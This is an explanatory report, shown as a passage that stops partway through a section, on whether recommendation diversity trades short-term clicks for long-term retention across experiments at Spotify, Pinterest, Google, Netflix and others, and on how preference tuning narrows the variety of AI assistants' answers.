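# Recommendation diversity, clicks and retention: the experiments and what they imply for AI assistants

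## What variety, clicks, retention and preference tuning mean

A recommender system is software that decides which items from a large catalogue a person sees first, such as the videos on a start page, the songs in a playlist or the stories at the top of a news site. Most such systems learn from behaviour. Someone who clicks on a cycling video today will see more cycling videos tomorrow, and that day they will usually click more than they would on a mixed feed. Researchers and platforms disagree about what happens over the next month. The viewer may tire of cycling and stop opening the app, in which case a more varied feed would have lost a few clicks but kept the user. Or the viewer may just like cycling, in which case the varied feed would have lost clicks without any benefit. A well-made varied feed may also get just as many clicks from the start.

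The question now also comes up with AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Their developers train them on human ratings of their answers, which tends to make the answers more alike. Whether lessons from feeds apply to assistants depends on what a few loosely used terms mean.

### How a recommender fills a page

Large recommenders generally work in three stages. First, methods that need little computation pick a few hundred candidates from millions of items, for example whatever people with a similar history liked or whatever is popular in the country. A model that needs more computation then scores each candidate, usually by estimating the chance that the user will click on it, play it to the end or save it. The last stage arranges the page. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes the home screen of Spotify, the music and podcast service, as a ranked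 set of "shelves", each holding a ranked set of "cards". Machine learning algorithms and human editors order both.

Engineers can add variety at any stage. They can widen the pool of candidates, or give a bonus to items outside the person's known interests, which is called exploration. The arranging stage is the natural place to add variety, though, because it is the only stage that deals with the slate, the whole set of items that appear together. A scoring model that rates items one at a time can give top scores to ten near-identical videos.

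Suppose the model puts the chance of a click at 10% for one cycling video, 9% for a second and 7% for a cooking video. A simple rule might subtract three points from any item whose topic is already on the page. The second cycling video drops to 6 and the cooking video takes its place. By the model's estimate, that slot now gets seven clicks per hundred views instead of nine. This short-term loss of clicks assumes that the second cycling video is just as appealing next to the first. If people enjoy each further item of the same kind a little less (satiation), the 9% was too high and the true loss is smaller.

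### Variety of what, and for whom

Diversity, or variety, means how different the items in a set are from one another, so it depends on which set is measured. The set can be what the platform shows or what the person consumes, and the platform controls only the first. It can also cover a single page or a longer period. A feed that shows the same ten very different items every morning has varied pages but little variety over a month, while a feed that covers a single new topic each day has little variety on any page but much more over the month.

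For consumption, researchers also separate individual diversity, the spread of what one person consumes, from aggregate diversity, the spread across all users. A common yardstick for either is Shannon entropy. Take the share $s_c$ of a person's streams that falls in each category $c$, and compute

$$H = -\sum_c s_c \ln s_c$$

If all of someone's streams are comedy podcasts, the single share is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the entropy is 0. An even split between comedy and sport gives −(0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5), which is 0.69. A 90/10 split also covers two categories but gives only 0.33, because most of the streams fall in one of them. Spotify had thirteen podcast categories when Holtz and colleagues ran their study, so the highest possible score was ln 13, or about 2.56.

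Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of categories, which is easier to interpret. It is 1 for the comedy fan, 2 for the even split, and about 1.4 for the 90/10 listener. Because this measure treats every pair of categories as equally far apart, some researchers use the generalist-specialist score (GS-score) instead of using categories. It is the average similarity between a person's items and the centre of their taste.

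Individual and aggregate diversity can move in opposite directions. Holtz and colleagues give the example of a platform with four users and four items, A, B, C and D. At first, each user consumes a single, different item. A recommender then steers all four users to both A and B. Each user's entropy rises from 0 to 0.69, but the entropy of their combined consumption falls from 1.39 (four items in equal shares) to 0.69 because nobody consumes C or D any more.

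In one experiment, Spotify showed some users podcasts chosen from their music history and others the podcasts most popular in their demographic group. Users who got the personalised recommendations streamed 28.9% more podcasts. Among those who streamed any, the variety of each person's streams, measured by entropy, was 11.5% lower on average, while aggregate diversity was 6.0% higher. Spotify changed the degree of personalisation and measured variety as an outcome, so the experiment doesn't show how changing variety directly would have affected streams.

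### Clicks, staying, and how to tell cause from selection

Engagement covers immediate responses such as clicks, saves, streams and watch time. Its simplest measure is the click-through rate, the share of recommendations that people click on. Retention is the share of users who are still active after a given period, and churn is the share who have left. If 920 of 1,000 people who used an app on the first of the month are still using it on the thirtieth, retention is 92% and churn is 8%. Daily active users (DAU), the number of people who use a service on a given day, often stands in for retention, although it also rises when existing users return more often or new ones sign up.

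Companies mostly watch engagement because they can measure it quickly. In their review of field tests, *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019), Jannach and Jugovac note that subscription services often treat engagement as a proxy for retention, and they doubt that clicks always reflect long-term value. In one of their examples, a new algorithm at Google News raised clicks on the recommendations by about 30% among relatively active readers, but those clicks came from other parts of the page, and total clicks on the site did not rise. Retention is hard to measure. Netflix, for example, loses so few subscribers in any period that it has trouble tying a change in churn to a change in its algorithm, which is why test length and surrogates (quick measures that predict slow ones) matter so much later in this report.

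The standard tool is the A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to two versions of its product and compares the outcomes. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, taste, loyalty and everything else, including things nobody recorded. A difference in outcomes that is too large to be due to chance must therefore be caused by the version.

A correlation alone does not show cause. Anderson and colleagues found in 2020, in observational data from Spotify, that people with more diverse listening were less likely to leave. The variety may have kept them, or people who love music may both listen widely and stay, in which case pushing other people towards variety might do nothing. Jannach and Jugovac give a clearer example from a tourism website, where visitors who used a conversational recommender were twice as likely to ask about accommodation. Those visitors had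 chosen to use it, and may have had firmer travel plans than the rest.

Selection can also affect a randomised experiment, as it did with Spotify's 11.5% figure. Someone who streams nothing has an entropy of zero, so Holtz and colleagues compared only people who streamed at least one podcast. But the personal recommendations drew more people into that group, and a newcomer who streams a single comedy podcast also has an entropy of zero. Some of the apparent narrowing could therefore come from a change in who was listening. The researchers say the result is not causal at the level of the user.

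### How preference tuning works

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. If it is asked the same question ten times, it draws ten answers from that distribution, which may be broad or narrow. A base model, which has been trained on web text but not yet post-trained, has a broad one. Developers then post-train it in stages. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) describes the stages of the classic process.

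Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. First, supervised fine-tuning trains the language model to imitate example answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which one people will prefer. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but fits the language model directly to the pairs, without a separate reward model. In this report, preference tuning means methods like these, which train a model towards answers that people, or a model of their judgements, rate higher. It does not include supervised fine-tuning on its own.

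The narrowing follows from the arithmetic of that last stage. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the known solution to the problem that the training sets:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Here $R(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for straying. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. At β = 0.05, the value that Kirk and colleagues used, the higher-reward answer becomes $e^2$, or 7.4, times as likely as the other. The even split becomes 88 to 12, and its entropy drops from 0.69 to 0.37. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the ratio is about $10^{43}$, so users practically never see the second answer, even if they would have liked it only slightly less. *What Is Lost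 in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) points out that the same mechanism can turn a slight majority among raters into a model that gives the majority's preferred answer almost every time.

Even when two answers earn the same reward, the formula leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, so a good but unusual answer never catches up with a good and common one. Human raters may also favour the common one. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared the helpfulness scores within 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct. Raters leaned towards the more typical text, meaning the text to which an untuned model gave the higher probability. In the formula, this bias raises the old probability to a power greater than one. If the power were two, an answer three times as common as its rival would become nine times as common,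 even if the two were equally good. But equally correct answers need not be equally good. Familiar wording may be clearer, so some of what Zhang and colleagues call bias could be sound judgement.

### How much variety the training removes

In an earlier study, Kirk and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The 16 summaries were far more alike, in wording and in meaning, after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning alone. Diversity across different posts fell only slightly. A test of whether the outputs contradicted one another showed no real difference. Initial experiments on general instructions showed none either, which the researchers suspected was because their metrics suit short texts.

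The formula above implies that a stronger penalty for straying should preserve variety, but when Kirk and colleagues raised the penalty, the variety for a given post fell further. The formula describes where training would end if it solved its problem perfectly, and actual runs evidently need not reach that point.

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They measured similarity using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, so that a similarity of 1 means the same content. In 79% of cases, the 50 answers from one model had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, at 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two models returned the same sentence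 word for word.

Jiang and colleagues studied finished models and did not compare them before and after preference tuning. They leave open whether the sameness comes from tuning, shared training data or something else. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20 to 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the 0.8 mark because both answered the same request. The pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and a river turned up in 80.5% of the answers. They regard the question as unresolved. On their numbers, the concentration looks real to me, though smaller than the headline suggests.

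*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) is the better source on the effect of training itself. The researchers studied Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt at each stage, across 15 tasks. The base model gave about 3.4 effectively different answers out of 16, and the finished models about 1.8. Vocabulary stayed varied or became more so, which means the tuned models were using different words for the same content. The loss of diversity occurred at different stages in the family's two main lines, Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly.

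| Share of the base model's variety | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Change at supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% |
| Change at preference tuning (DPO) | −4% | −23% |
| Change at reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | +4% | −5% |
| Left at the end | 38% | 34% |

Preference tuning does remove variety, and it removed a good deal in the Instruct line, but imitating example answers removed more in both lines. The Think line learned from the output of only two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute its steep early loss of variety to that. Most of the narrowing came from imitation rather than human ratings, at least in this one family of fairly small models.

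Some of the lost variety was also not worth having. On a programming test, less than a tenth of the drop remained when the researchers counted only correct answers, so most of the lost variety was in wrong answers. On a test of following exact instructions, 83% of the drop remained. In story writing, an AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6, so a reader who asked for several got very similar ones.

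Tuned models can still produce some of this variety when prompted differently. Zhang and colleagues asked them for five answers with a probability attached to each, and in creative writing the answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from a plain request. Schaeffer and colleagues also raised variety with prompts alone. Dierking and colleagues found that prompting has limits. They trained models towards one side of six cultural contrasts, such as individualism against collectivism. The models first came to favour that side by default, and with more training they increasingly failed to take the other side when told to. Refusal explained little of this. Mostly, the models could no longer identify which answer expressed the opposing view, and further training on that skill alone restored much of the lost ability. The training was deliberately one-sided, far more so than that of a commercial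 assistant, which combines several goals.

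## The view that variety costs clicks now and keeps users later

According to this view, a varied feed wins back the clicks it loses at first, because fewer people leave over the following months. The most direct evidence comes from Pinterest, an app where people browse and save images called Pins. In *Evolution of Multi-Objective Optimization at Pinterest Home Feed*, published on the company's engineering blog in April 2026, He, He and colleagues reported that people saved more Pins on the first day after the team removed the step that keeps the home feed varied. By the second week, the effect on saves was negative and sessions were shorter.

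### What Pinterest took out

Diversification happens in the last stage of the recommender, which arranges the page. In 2021 Pinterest began using a determinantal point process (DPP) there, a method that scores a set of items together. It builds a table with each item's relevance on the diagonal and the similarity of each pair off the diagonal, and it favours sets whose table has a large determinant. For two items, the determinant is the product of their relevance scores minus the square of their similarity. Suppose two cycling Pins have relevance scores of 1.0 and 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8. Their determinant is 0.9 − 0.64 = 0.26. If a cooking Pin has a relevance of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.1 to the first cycling Pin, the determinant for that pair is 0.7 − 0.01 = 0.69, so the cooking Pin gets the slot even though it is less relevant than the second cycling Pin.

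Pinterest's engineers then ran an ablation, removing the DPP from the working system to see what it contributed. Time spent fell by over 2% after the first week. This is better evidence that variety has a causal effect than Spotify's podcast experiment, which changed personalisation and measured variety as an outcome. The Pinterest test changed variety directly.

The report is short, though. He and colleagues give no number of users, dates or confidence intervals. They don't say how much saves rose on the first day or fell later, or whether the results on saves and time came from the same test. They also don't say that they assigned users at random, although companies normally do so in live tests. By contrast, *Save, Revisit, Retain*, a 2025 Pinterest paper on a different feature, reports a test that ran from April 29 to June 26, 2025, with around 12 million users in each group. Pinterest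 has an audience of 619 million people a month, according to the trade publication Social Media Today, so it could easily have made its groups large enough to rule out chance as the cause of a 2% drop. The length of the test matters more, because nobody outside Pinterest can tell whether the loss kept growing, levelled off or faded.

The post also gives no figure for retention. It says repetitive content is likely to make people less willing to come back, but the saves and session time it reports are both measures of engagement. Average time spent can fall because some people left or because everyone stayed a little less each day. Other steps in the same chain also spread similar Pins apart, so the ablation probably removed only some of the feed's variety.

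### How common such reversals are

Some other evidence suggests that variety reduces clicks in the short run. In a small trial, *WatchLens* (2026) compared offering people more videos from the same category after each short video with offering them a mix from five categories. People offered the mix went back to the home feed more often instead of moving on to another suggested video, but they left the platform at about the same rate.

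Platforms have also seen changes whose early and later effects were opposite, though most of these changes had nothing to do with variety. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects several cases from a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking for clicks alone and began to count watch time as well. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. When YouTube later demoted videos it considered trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above that of a comparison group after three months. Facebook switched off some of its quality rules for a random group of users, who were more active on most measures after a month but less active after two years. These cases concern the quality of individual items, so they show only that early results can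 be a poor guide to later ones.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. They largely agreed that an effect rarely changes sign between the short and the long run, and that reversals are overrepresented in published work because they make better stories. They named three exceptions: changes to quality or relevance signals, very aggressive charging in games, and some pricing tests. They did not name variety, though a feed full of near-copies could count as a relevance problem.

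The same experts did support the second half of the view, that variety keeps people. Retention changes slowly, and they said a ranking change on social media takes around a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily active users. Their public example is a YouTube test that made the home page more varied. The number of people who watched at least one video a day rose, and the gain kept growing over more than four months, but the test didn't show the early loss that Pinterest saw.

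### How large a click loss can pay for itself

Suppose people click 100 times a month, and 80% of those who are active in one month are still active in the next. A user then stays for 1/(1 − 0.80) = 5 months on average and clicks 500 times. Now suppose that a more varied feed cuts clicks by 2%, to 98 a month, and raises retention to 81%. The average stay becomes 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26 months, and total clicks rise to about 516, or 3% more. For a group of 1,000 new users, the clicks arrive like this:

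| | Narrow feed | Varied feed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks in month 1 | 100,000 | 98,000 |
| Clicks in month 3 | 64,000 | 64,298 |
| Total after 5 months | 336,160 | 335,945 |
| Total after 6 months | 368,928 | 370,115 |
| Total over all months | 500,000 | 515,789 |

A two-week test would show only the 2% loss. The varied feed first gets more monthly clicks than the other feed in month 3, and only in month 6 does it make up the clicks it lost at the start.

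The largest click loss that a retention gain can cover has a simple form. If monthly retention goes from $r_0$ to $r_1$, the break-even loss is

$$\frac{r_1 - r_0}{1 - r_0}$$

The fraction divides the share of users that the varied feed keeps from leaving each month by the share who used to leave. In the example, variety prevents 1 point of the 20 points of monthly departures, so the feed can lose up to 5% of its clicks and still break even. The same one-point gain is worth more to a service that people rarely leave. At 95% retention, it prevents a fifth of departures and offsets a 20% loss of clicks.

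The calculation assumes that the chance of staying is the same every month, but real users leave fastest at the beginning. It also assumes that the retention gain lasts and that the platform values a click in six months as much as one today. A company that prefers early clicks needs a larger retention gain. A subscription service, which earns money by the month, may hardly care about the lost clicks.

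### Why a narrow feed might lose people

The platform teams offer three explanations. The simplest is satiation, which wears off after a break. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, put both the fall in enjoyment and the recovery into a formula. Leaving out random noise, the enjoyment $\mu_t$ that a person gets from a kind of item at step $t$ is

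$$\mu_t = b - \lambda s_t, \qquad s_t = \gamma\,(s_{t-1} + u_{t-1})$$

Here $b$ is the enjoyment when the person is fresh, and $s_t$ is the level of satiation, which starts at zero. The term $u_{t-1}$ is 1 if the previous item was of that kind and 0 otherwise. The number $\gamma$ sets how much satiation carries over from one step to the next, and $\lambda$ sets how much satiation reduces enjoyment.

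If a cycling video has $b$ = 10, $\lambda$ = 4 and $\gamma$ = 0.5, four in a row are worth 10, 8, 7 and 6.5, a total of 31.5. Replacing the second with a cooking video worth 7.5 changes the values to 10, 7.5, 9 and 7.5, a total of 34. The swap lowers the value of the second video by half a point, because another cycling video would have been worth 8. By the third video the mixed sequence is ahead, because the break let some of the appetite for cycling come back.

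Leqi and colleagues prove that when every kind of item is equally appealing and equally tiring, showing each kind in turn is the best policy. When the kinds differ, always showing what would please the user most at that moment can be a mistake, because it can be better to hold back a favourite until its appeal has recovered.

Satiation explains shorter sessions better than it explains lost users. In the model, the appetite for cycling also recovers while the person is asleep or at work, so someone who closes a tedious feed on Tuesday may enjoy it again on Thursday. Boredom would drive people away for good only if it outlasted the break. In *CIRS*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, and concluded that overexposure to similar items lowers satisfaction. They then built a recommender that accounts for overexposure, and in a simulation it earned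 more total satisfaction than the recommenders they compared it with. But they had programmed the simulated users to quit when bored, so the simulation shows what a platform gains if bored people leave and doesn't measure how often real people do.

A second explanation is that variety uncovers interests the recommender hadn't detected. Suppose the usual cycling video gets nine clicks per hundred views, and the system tries ten unfamiliar topics for a hundred views each. Nine of them get seven clicks each, and one, say woodworking, gets twelve. The nine weaker topics lose 18 clicks and woodworking gains 3, so the trial loses 15 clicks overall. After that, woodworking gets 3 more clicks per hundred views than cycling did, which makes up the loss after another 500 views. The platform never makes up the loss if the user leaves before then, but if woodworking gives the user a reason to stay, the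 benefit is much larger than the extra clicks.

The third explanation is that, without such trials, a recommender can keep narrowing its own feed, because people can click only on what they see. A feed that is mostly cycling produces clicks that are mostly on cycling. The next version of the model trains on those clicks, which include a lot of data about cycling and none about woodworking, so the next feed is narrower still. Describing this loop at Pinterest, He and colleagues add that variety became more valuable to users as the system began to react to their behaviour in real time.

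*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) models a user whose interests shift in response to recommendations, and works out when those interests can drift without limit from where they began. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) found in simulations that repeatedly training a system on its own recommendations made users behave more alike. The users whose behaviour converged most tended to benefit least from the system.

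An A/B test may also miss some of the loop's effect. If one model learns from the clicks of both the narrow and varied groups, each group's data affects the other's recommendations, so the test can understate the effect of switching the whole platform.

### Google's test of spread against surprise

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, tested exploration on a Google recommendation platform with billions of users, which they do not name. Their system picked hundreds of candidates from a pool of 10 million items, and a separate ranking system then ordered them for the page. It learned by reinforcement learning, with a good response from the user as the reward. The team compared three ways of adding exploration:

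- Entropy regularisation gives the system a bonus for spreading its probabilities more evenly over all items. A setting, α, controls the size of the bonus.
- Intrinsic motivation multiplies the reward by four when a user enjoys an item from a topic they had not touched in the past seven days. An item the user ignores earns nothing extra, since four times zero is zero.
- Actionable representation marks the items in a user's history that were both surprising and enjoyed, which helps the system to follow up on the discovery.

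The team used logs of past behaviour to score each version on four qualities. Accuracy is how well the top 50 recommendations match what the user went on to consume. Diversity is the share of pairs of recommended items that come from different topics. Novelty is higher, meaning closer to zero, when the items are less popular overall. Serendipity is the share of recommendations that the user liked and that came from a topic that wasn't in their history. The last row of the table shows the live test's results on the platform's main measure of user enjoyment. The test compared each version with the baseline, except the one with marked history, which it compared with the version that had only the surprise bonus.

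| | Baseline | Entropy, α = 0.1 | Entropy, α = 0.5 | Surprise bonus | Surprise bonus and marked history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Topic diversity | 0.784 | 0.817 | 0.861 | 0.860 | 0.859 |
| Item novelty | −10.16 | −9.61 | −9.13 | −10.25 | −10.20 |
| Topic serendipity | 0.037 | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| Enjoyment, live | – | no significant gain | slightly worse | better | better again |

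The strong entropy setting and the surprise bonus produced practically the same diversity, but only the surprise bonus improved enjoyment. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference either, because the weak entropy setting was as accurate as the surprise bonus and still brought no significant gain. Serendipity set the two successful versions apart. Chen and colleagues conclude that more diversity or novelty alone does not necessarily improve the experience, and they hypothesize that serendipity does. Their evidence comes from a handful of versions, and they never varied serendipity while holding everything else fixed. When they defined surprise by a new content provider instead of a new topic, the bonus did not change the main measure.

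In the live tests, both the surprise bonus and the marked history also increased the number of days on which people came back, which is retention or something close to it. During the six weeks of the surprise-bonus test, users engaged with more topics each week than the comparison group, and the gap widened. The team also sorted users by their activity over the past 14 days into casual users, who had been active on one to four days, and core users, who visited regularly. Marking the history significantly increased the number of casual users who became core users.

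People came back more in that last test, but their recommendations were no more varied. The comparison group already had the surprise bonus, and diversity in the two versions was 0.860 and 0.859. The system had instead become better at following up on what people had discovered. The test also ran for only two weeks, which is short for a claim about the long term.

The study also shows little downside to the surprise bonus, and Chen and colleagues argue that exploration can improve the experience fairly soon. The main drawback they report for that version is lower accuracy on past logs, a measure that works against exploration because users could not respond to items the old system never showed them. With the strong entropy setting, accuracy fell further, serendipity dropped and live enjoyment was slightly worse.

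### How big the gains are in recent tests

*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test on a large video platform by Google researchers, including two from the 2021 team. A language model wrote a short description of each user's interests, summarising what they already watched and proposing related but new topics. For each request, the system picked one familiar interest and one new one at random and looked for videos to match. Over more than 30 days, watch time rose by 0.04% and the number of active users by 0.03%, both statistically significant.

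The treatment mixed old and new interests, so it does not isolate the effect of variety. Videos on new topics were shown 41% less often than videos on familiar ones, but people were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared. The 13.6% figure probably overstates the appeal of new topics, because the ranking system showed fewer of them and presumably kept the strongest. Most of the gain in watch time came from casual users. Wang and colleagues attribute this to better guesses from little data and fuller coverage of the few things these users like, both of which are forms of relevance.

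*ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a feedback loop at Kuaishou, in which the recommender learns from responses to videos it chose itself. The system occasionally inserts a video drawn at random from the whole pool at a random place in the feed. A second model learns from the responses to these videos and borrows from the main model only where the main model predicts better. In a test on 10% of users, daily active users rose by 0.069% (95% confidence interval 0.01% to 0.13%), and LT7, the company's main retention measure, rose by 0.029%. The number of categories in which people showed a real interest rose by 0.097%. People finished more videos, and total watch time did not change significantly. Kuaishou changed the ranking model, and both variety and retention rose, so the extra variety may have kept people or may just have accompanied better predictions.

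Both teams stress that such gains are large in absolute terms and hard to get on a mature platform. Their comparison groups had feeds that engineers had tuned for years, so the tests measure the effect of adding a little more exploration to existing variety. Removing variety altogether could do more damage, as the 2% loss at Pinterest suggests.

Gains of this size still leave little room for lost clicks. If monthly retention rose by 0.03%, from 80% to 80.024%, the feed would prevent 0.12% of departures, which by the break-even formula would offset a 0.12% loss of clicks. A feed that gave up 2% of its clicks for that gain would end with about 1.9% fewer in total.

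## The view that relevance wins and variety shows no lasting gain

Sceptics about variety hold that people return to a service because it keeps finding things they want. On this view, variety helps only when it is a by-product of better matching, and adding it for its own sake brings no lasting gain. In randomised tests, making recommendations more personal has repeatedly raised use. Far fewer tests have changed variety itself and then measured whether people came back, and most of those found little or no effect.

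### The Spotify podcast experiment

Between April 18 and May 2, 2019, Holtz and colleagues studied 852,937 premium Spotify users in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on the service. The second slot of each user's home screen held a shelf of ten podcasts called "Podcasts to Try". For 405,401 users, a neural network picked the ten based on their music history and demographics. The other 447,536 saw the ten podcasts most popular among people of their gender, age group and country. Spotify did not update either list during the test, and the shelf disappeared once a user streamed or followed any podcast.

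Few people listened in either group. The comparison group streamed about 7.7 podcasts per hundred users in two weeks. The personal list raised that to 9.9, which is the 28.9% increase. The share of users who streamed at least one podcast rose by 36.3%.

The researchers estimated separate effects for people who would have streamed a podcast with either list and people who would have done so only with the personal list. This split rests on modelling assumptions, because nobody can observe which group a given user belongs to. People who needed the personal list streamed about 1.5 podcasts each, while those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly fewer with the personal list than with the other one. The whole gain therefore came from people who would not otherwise have streamed a podcast.

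The effect on variety depends on which users are averaged and where in the app the streams started. The table shows how the group with personal lists differed from the group with popular ones.

| | All streams | Streams from the home screen | Streams from elsewhere in the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams per user | +28.9% | +55.8% | +10.5% |
| Individual diversity, among people who streamed | −11.5% | −17.7% | −3.3% |
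| Individual diversity, all users | +21.2% | +29.8% | +7.4% |
| Aggregate diversity | +6.0% | +14.0% | no significant change |

The second and third rows have opposite signs because someone who streams nothing has an entropy of zero. With the personal list, about 36% more Spotify users streamed podcasts, which raised average variety across all users even though the average listener's variety was about 11.5% lower. Multiplying 1.36 by 0.885 gives 1.20, close to the 21% rise across all users.

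Holtz and colleagues estimate that entropy fell by 11.3% among people who would have listened anyway, almost the same as in the raw comparison, so newcomers do not explain the narrowing. Some of the drop may come from how podcasts are tagged. Podcast makers choose their own category tags, and the researchers split each stream evenly across them. A single stream of a podcast with four tags therefore scores ln 4, or 1.39, while a stream of a podcast with one tag scores 0. If the personal lists contained more podcasts with one tag, measured variety would fall even if people sampled just as many shows. The researchers could not tell how much of the drop came from this, though they think a show with fewer tags probably does cover less ground.

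The researchers kept tracking the same users until July 17, 2019. The differences in streams and in both kinds of diversity shrank quickly once the test ended, and some disappeared. During the follow-up, Spotify showed podcasts on the home screen much more in some weeks than in others, which makes the later figures harder to interpret. Still, two weeks of narrower recommendations had no visible lasting effect on what people chose, and the extra listening didn't last either.

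Holtz and colleagues call their result an "engagement-diversity trade-off" and warn that lost variety could raise churn. The experiment supports the trade-off, at least for a recommender that aims only to increase listening. But nobody received a list that was equally personal and more varied, and retention was not among the main outcomes, so the experiment doesn't support the warning. Holtz and colleagues take the link to churn from a correlation that Anderson and colleagues found in Spotify's listening data, and they say their warning applies only if that link is causal.

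### Better matching at Netflix and elsewhere

Better matching also raised use at Netflix, where variety went up instead of down. Netflix periodically keeps a small share of its subscribers on a frozen version of its recommender to measure the combined effect of its updates. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) analysed one such test of 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the original algorithms, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the test, such as new ranking models and new weights for plays and thumbs-up ratings. None of these changes aimed to promote less popular titles.

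With the updates, people watched 0.37% more hours, played something on 0.21% more days and played 1.2% more distinct titles. Their viewing also became less concentrated across the whole group. Aridor and colleagues measure concentration by adding up the squares of each title's share $s_j$ of all plays:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_j s_j^2$$

The index is 0.5 when two titles each get half the plays, and 0.82 when the split is 90/10. The updates lowered it by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. The most popular 5% of titles lost share, mostly to titles in the middle of the popularity ranking. The share of the least popular half barely changed.

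Aridor and colleagues explain the shift with a model in which a recommender suggests a hit whenever it has too little data to identify someone's favourite. Suppose a viewer would most enjoy a moderately popular documentary. An older system can't identify it, so it suggests a hit, and the viewer may watch nothing. A better system learns more from the same few plays and suggests the documentary. Obscure titles gain little because they produce too little data even for the better system, and few people would rank them first anyway.

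In this account variety rises because matching improves, as the sceptics would expect. The gain in use also held steady or grew over the 60 days. But Netflix changed the whole system, and variety was again an outcome, so the test cannot rule out that the extra variety helped. People finished more titles, but the share of plays that lasted at least 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share of thumbs-up ratings. The researchers suspect people were also playing titles they would otherwise have skipped.

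Two months of updates improves relevance only a little. Aridor and colleagues cite a model-based estimate that going back to the leading method of ten years ago would cut the number of days with a play by 4%, about 20 times the size of the 0.21% gain.

Tests on a social network and at an online retailer also support this view. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised engagement and moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction. An experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, cited in *Designing Inclusive Platforms*, removed personalisation, and both engagement and sales fell.

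*Algorithms vs. Peers* (Huang, Ji and Lin, 2025) reports an experiment with over 2.1 million users of WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social app. Sharing between friends exposed people to more novel content, but people engaged more with novel content when an algorithm had chosen it. Sceptics can read this as a sign that unfamiliar content helps only when it is well matched to the user.

Whether personalisation narrows or widens what people consume seems to depend partly on what it replaces. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) compared "customers who bought this also bought" suggestions with no suggestions at a large North American retailer with 1.14 million users and 82,290 products. The suggestions lowered aggregate diversity, while individual diversity stayed the same or rose, the opposite of the Spotify result on both counts.

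Holtz and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences in algorithm, setting and measure, since the retail study counted sales of individual products and theirs counted categories. The comparison groups probably matter too. Spotify's comparison list showed everyone in a demographic group the same ten podcasts, so almost any personal list would have spread listening out more. The retailer's comparison group had no list steering shoppers to the same products.

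*The Editor and the Algorithm* reports an experiment at a major German news outlet that compared algorithmic recommendations with human editors' choices on the home page. According to Holtz and colleagues, the personalisation narrowed what each person read, even in unpersonalised parts of the site.

At Spotify, use rose while the variety in each listener's plays fell, and at Netflix, use rose along with the number of different titles each person played. Over a few weeks, then, use can grow whether variety rises or falls.

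### Tests that changed variety itself

Twitter ran one of the few trials that tested how variety affects retention months later. The variety was in the people a newcomer followed, not in the topics of a feed. Su, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks*, started from 4.2 million people who joined in 2016. During sign-up, Twitter suggested accounts to follow, drawn mostly from each person's phone and email contacts and from friends of those contacts. The researchers treated two accounts as similar if the same people followed both, and grouped the suggestions into clusters of similar accounts. About 500,000 newcomers had enough suggestions in at least three clusters to take part.

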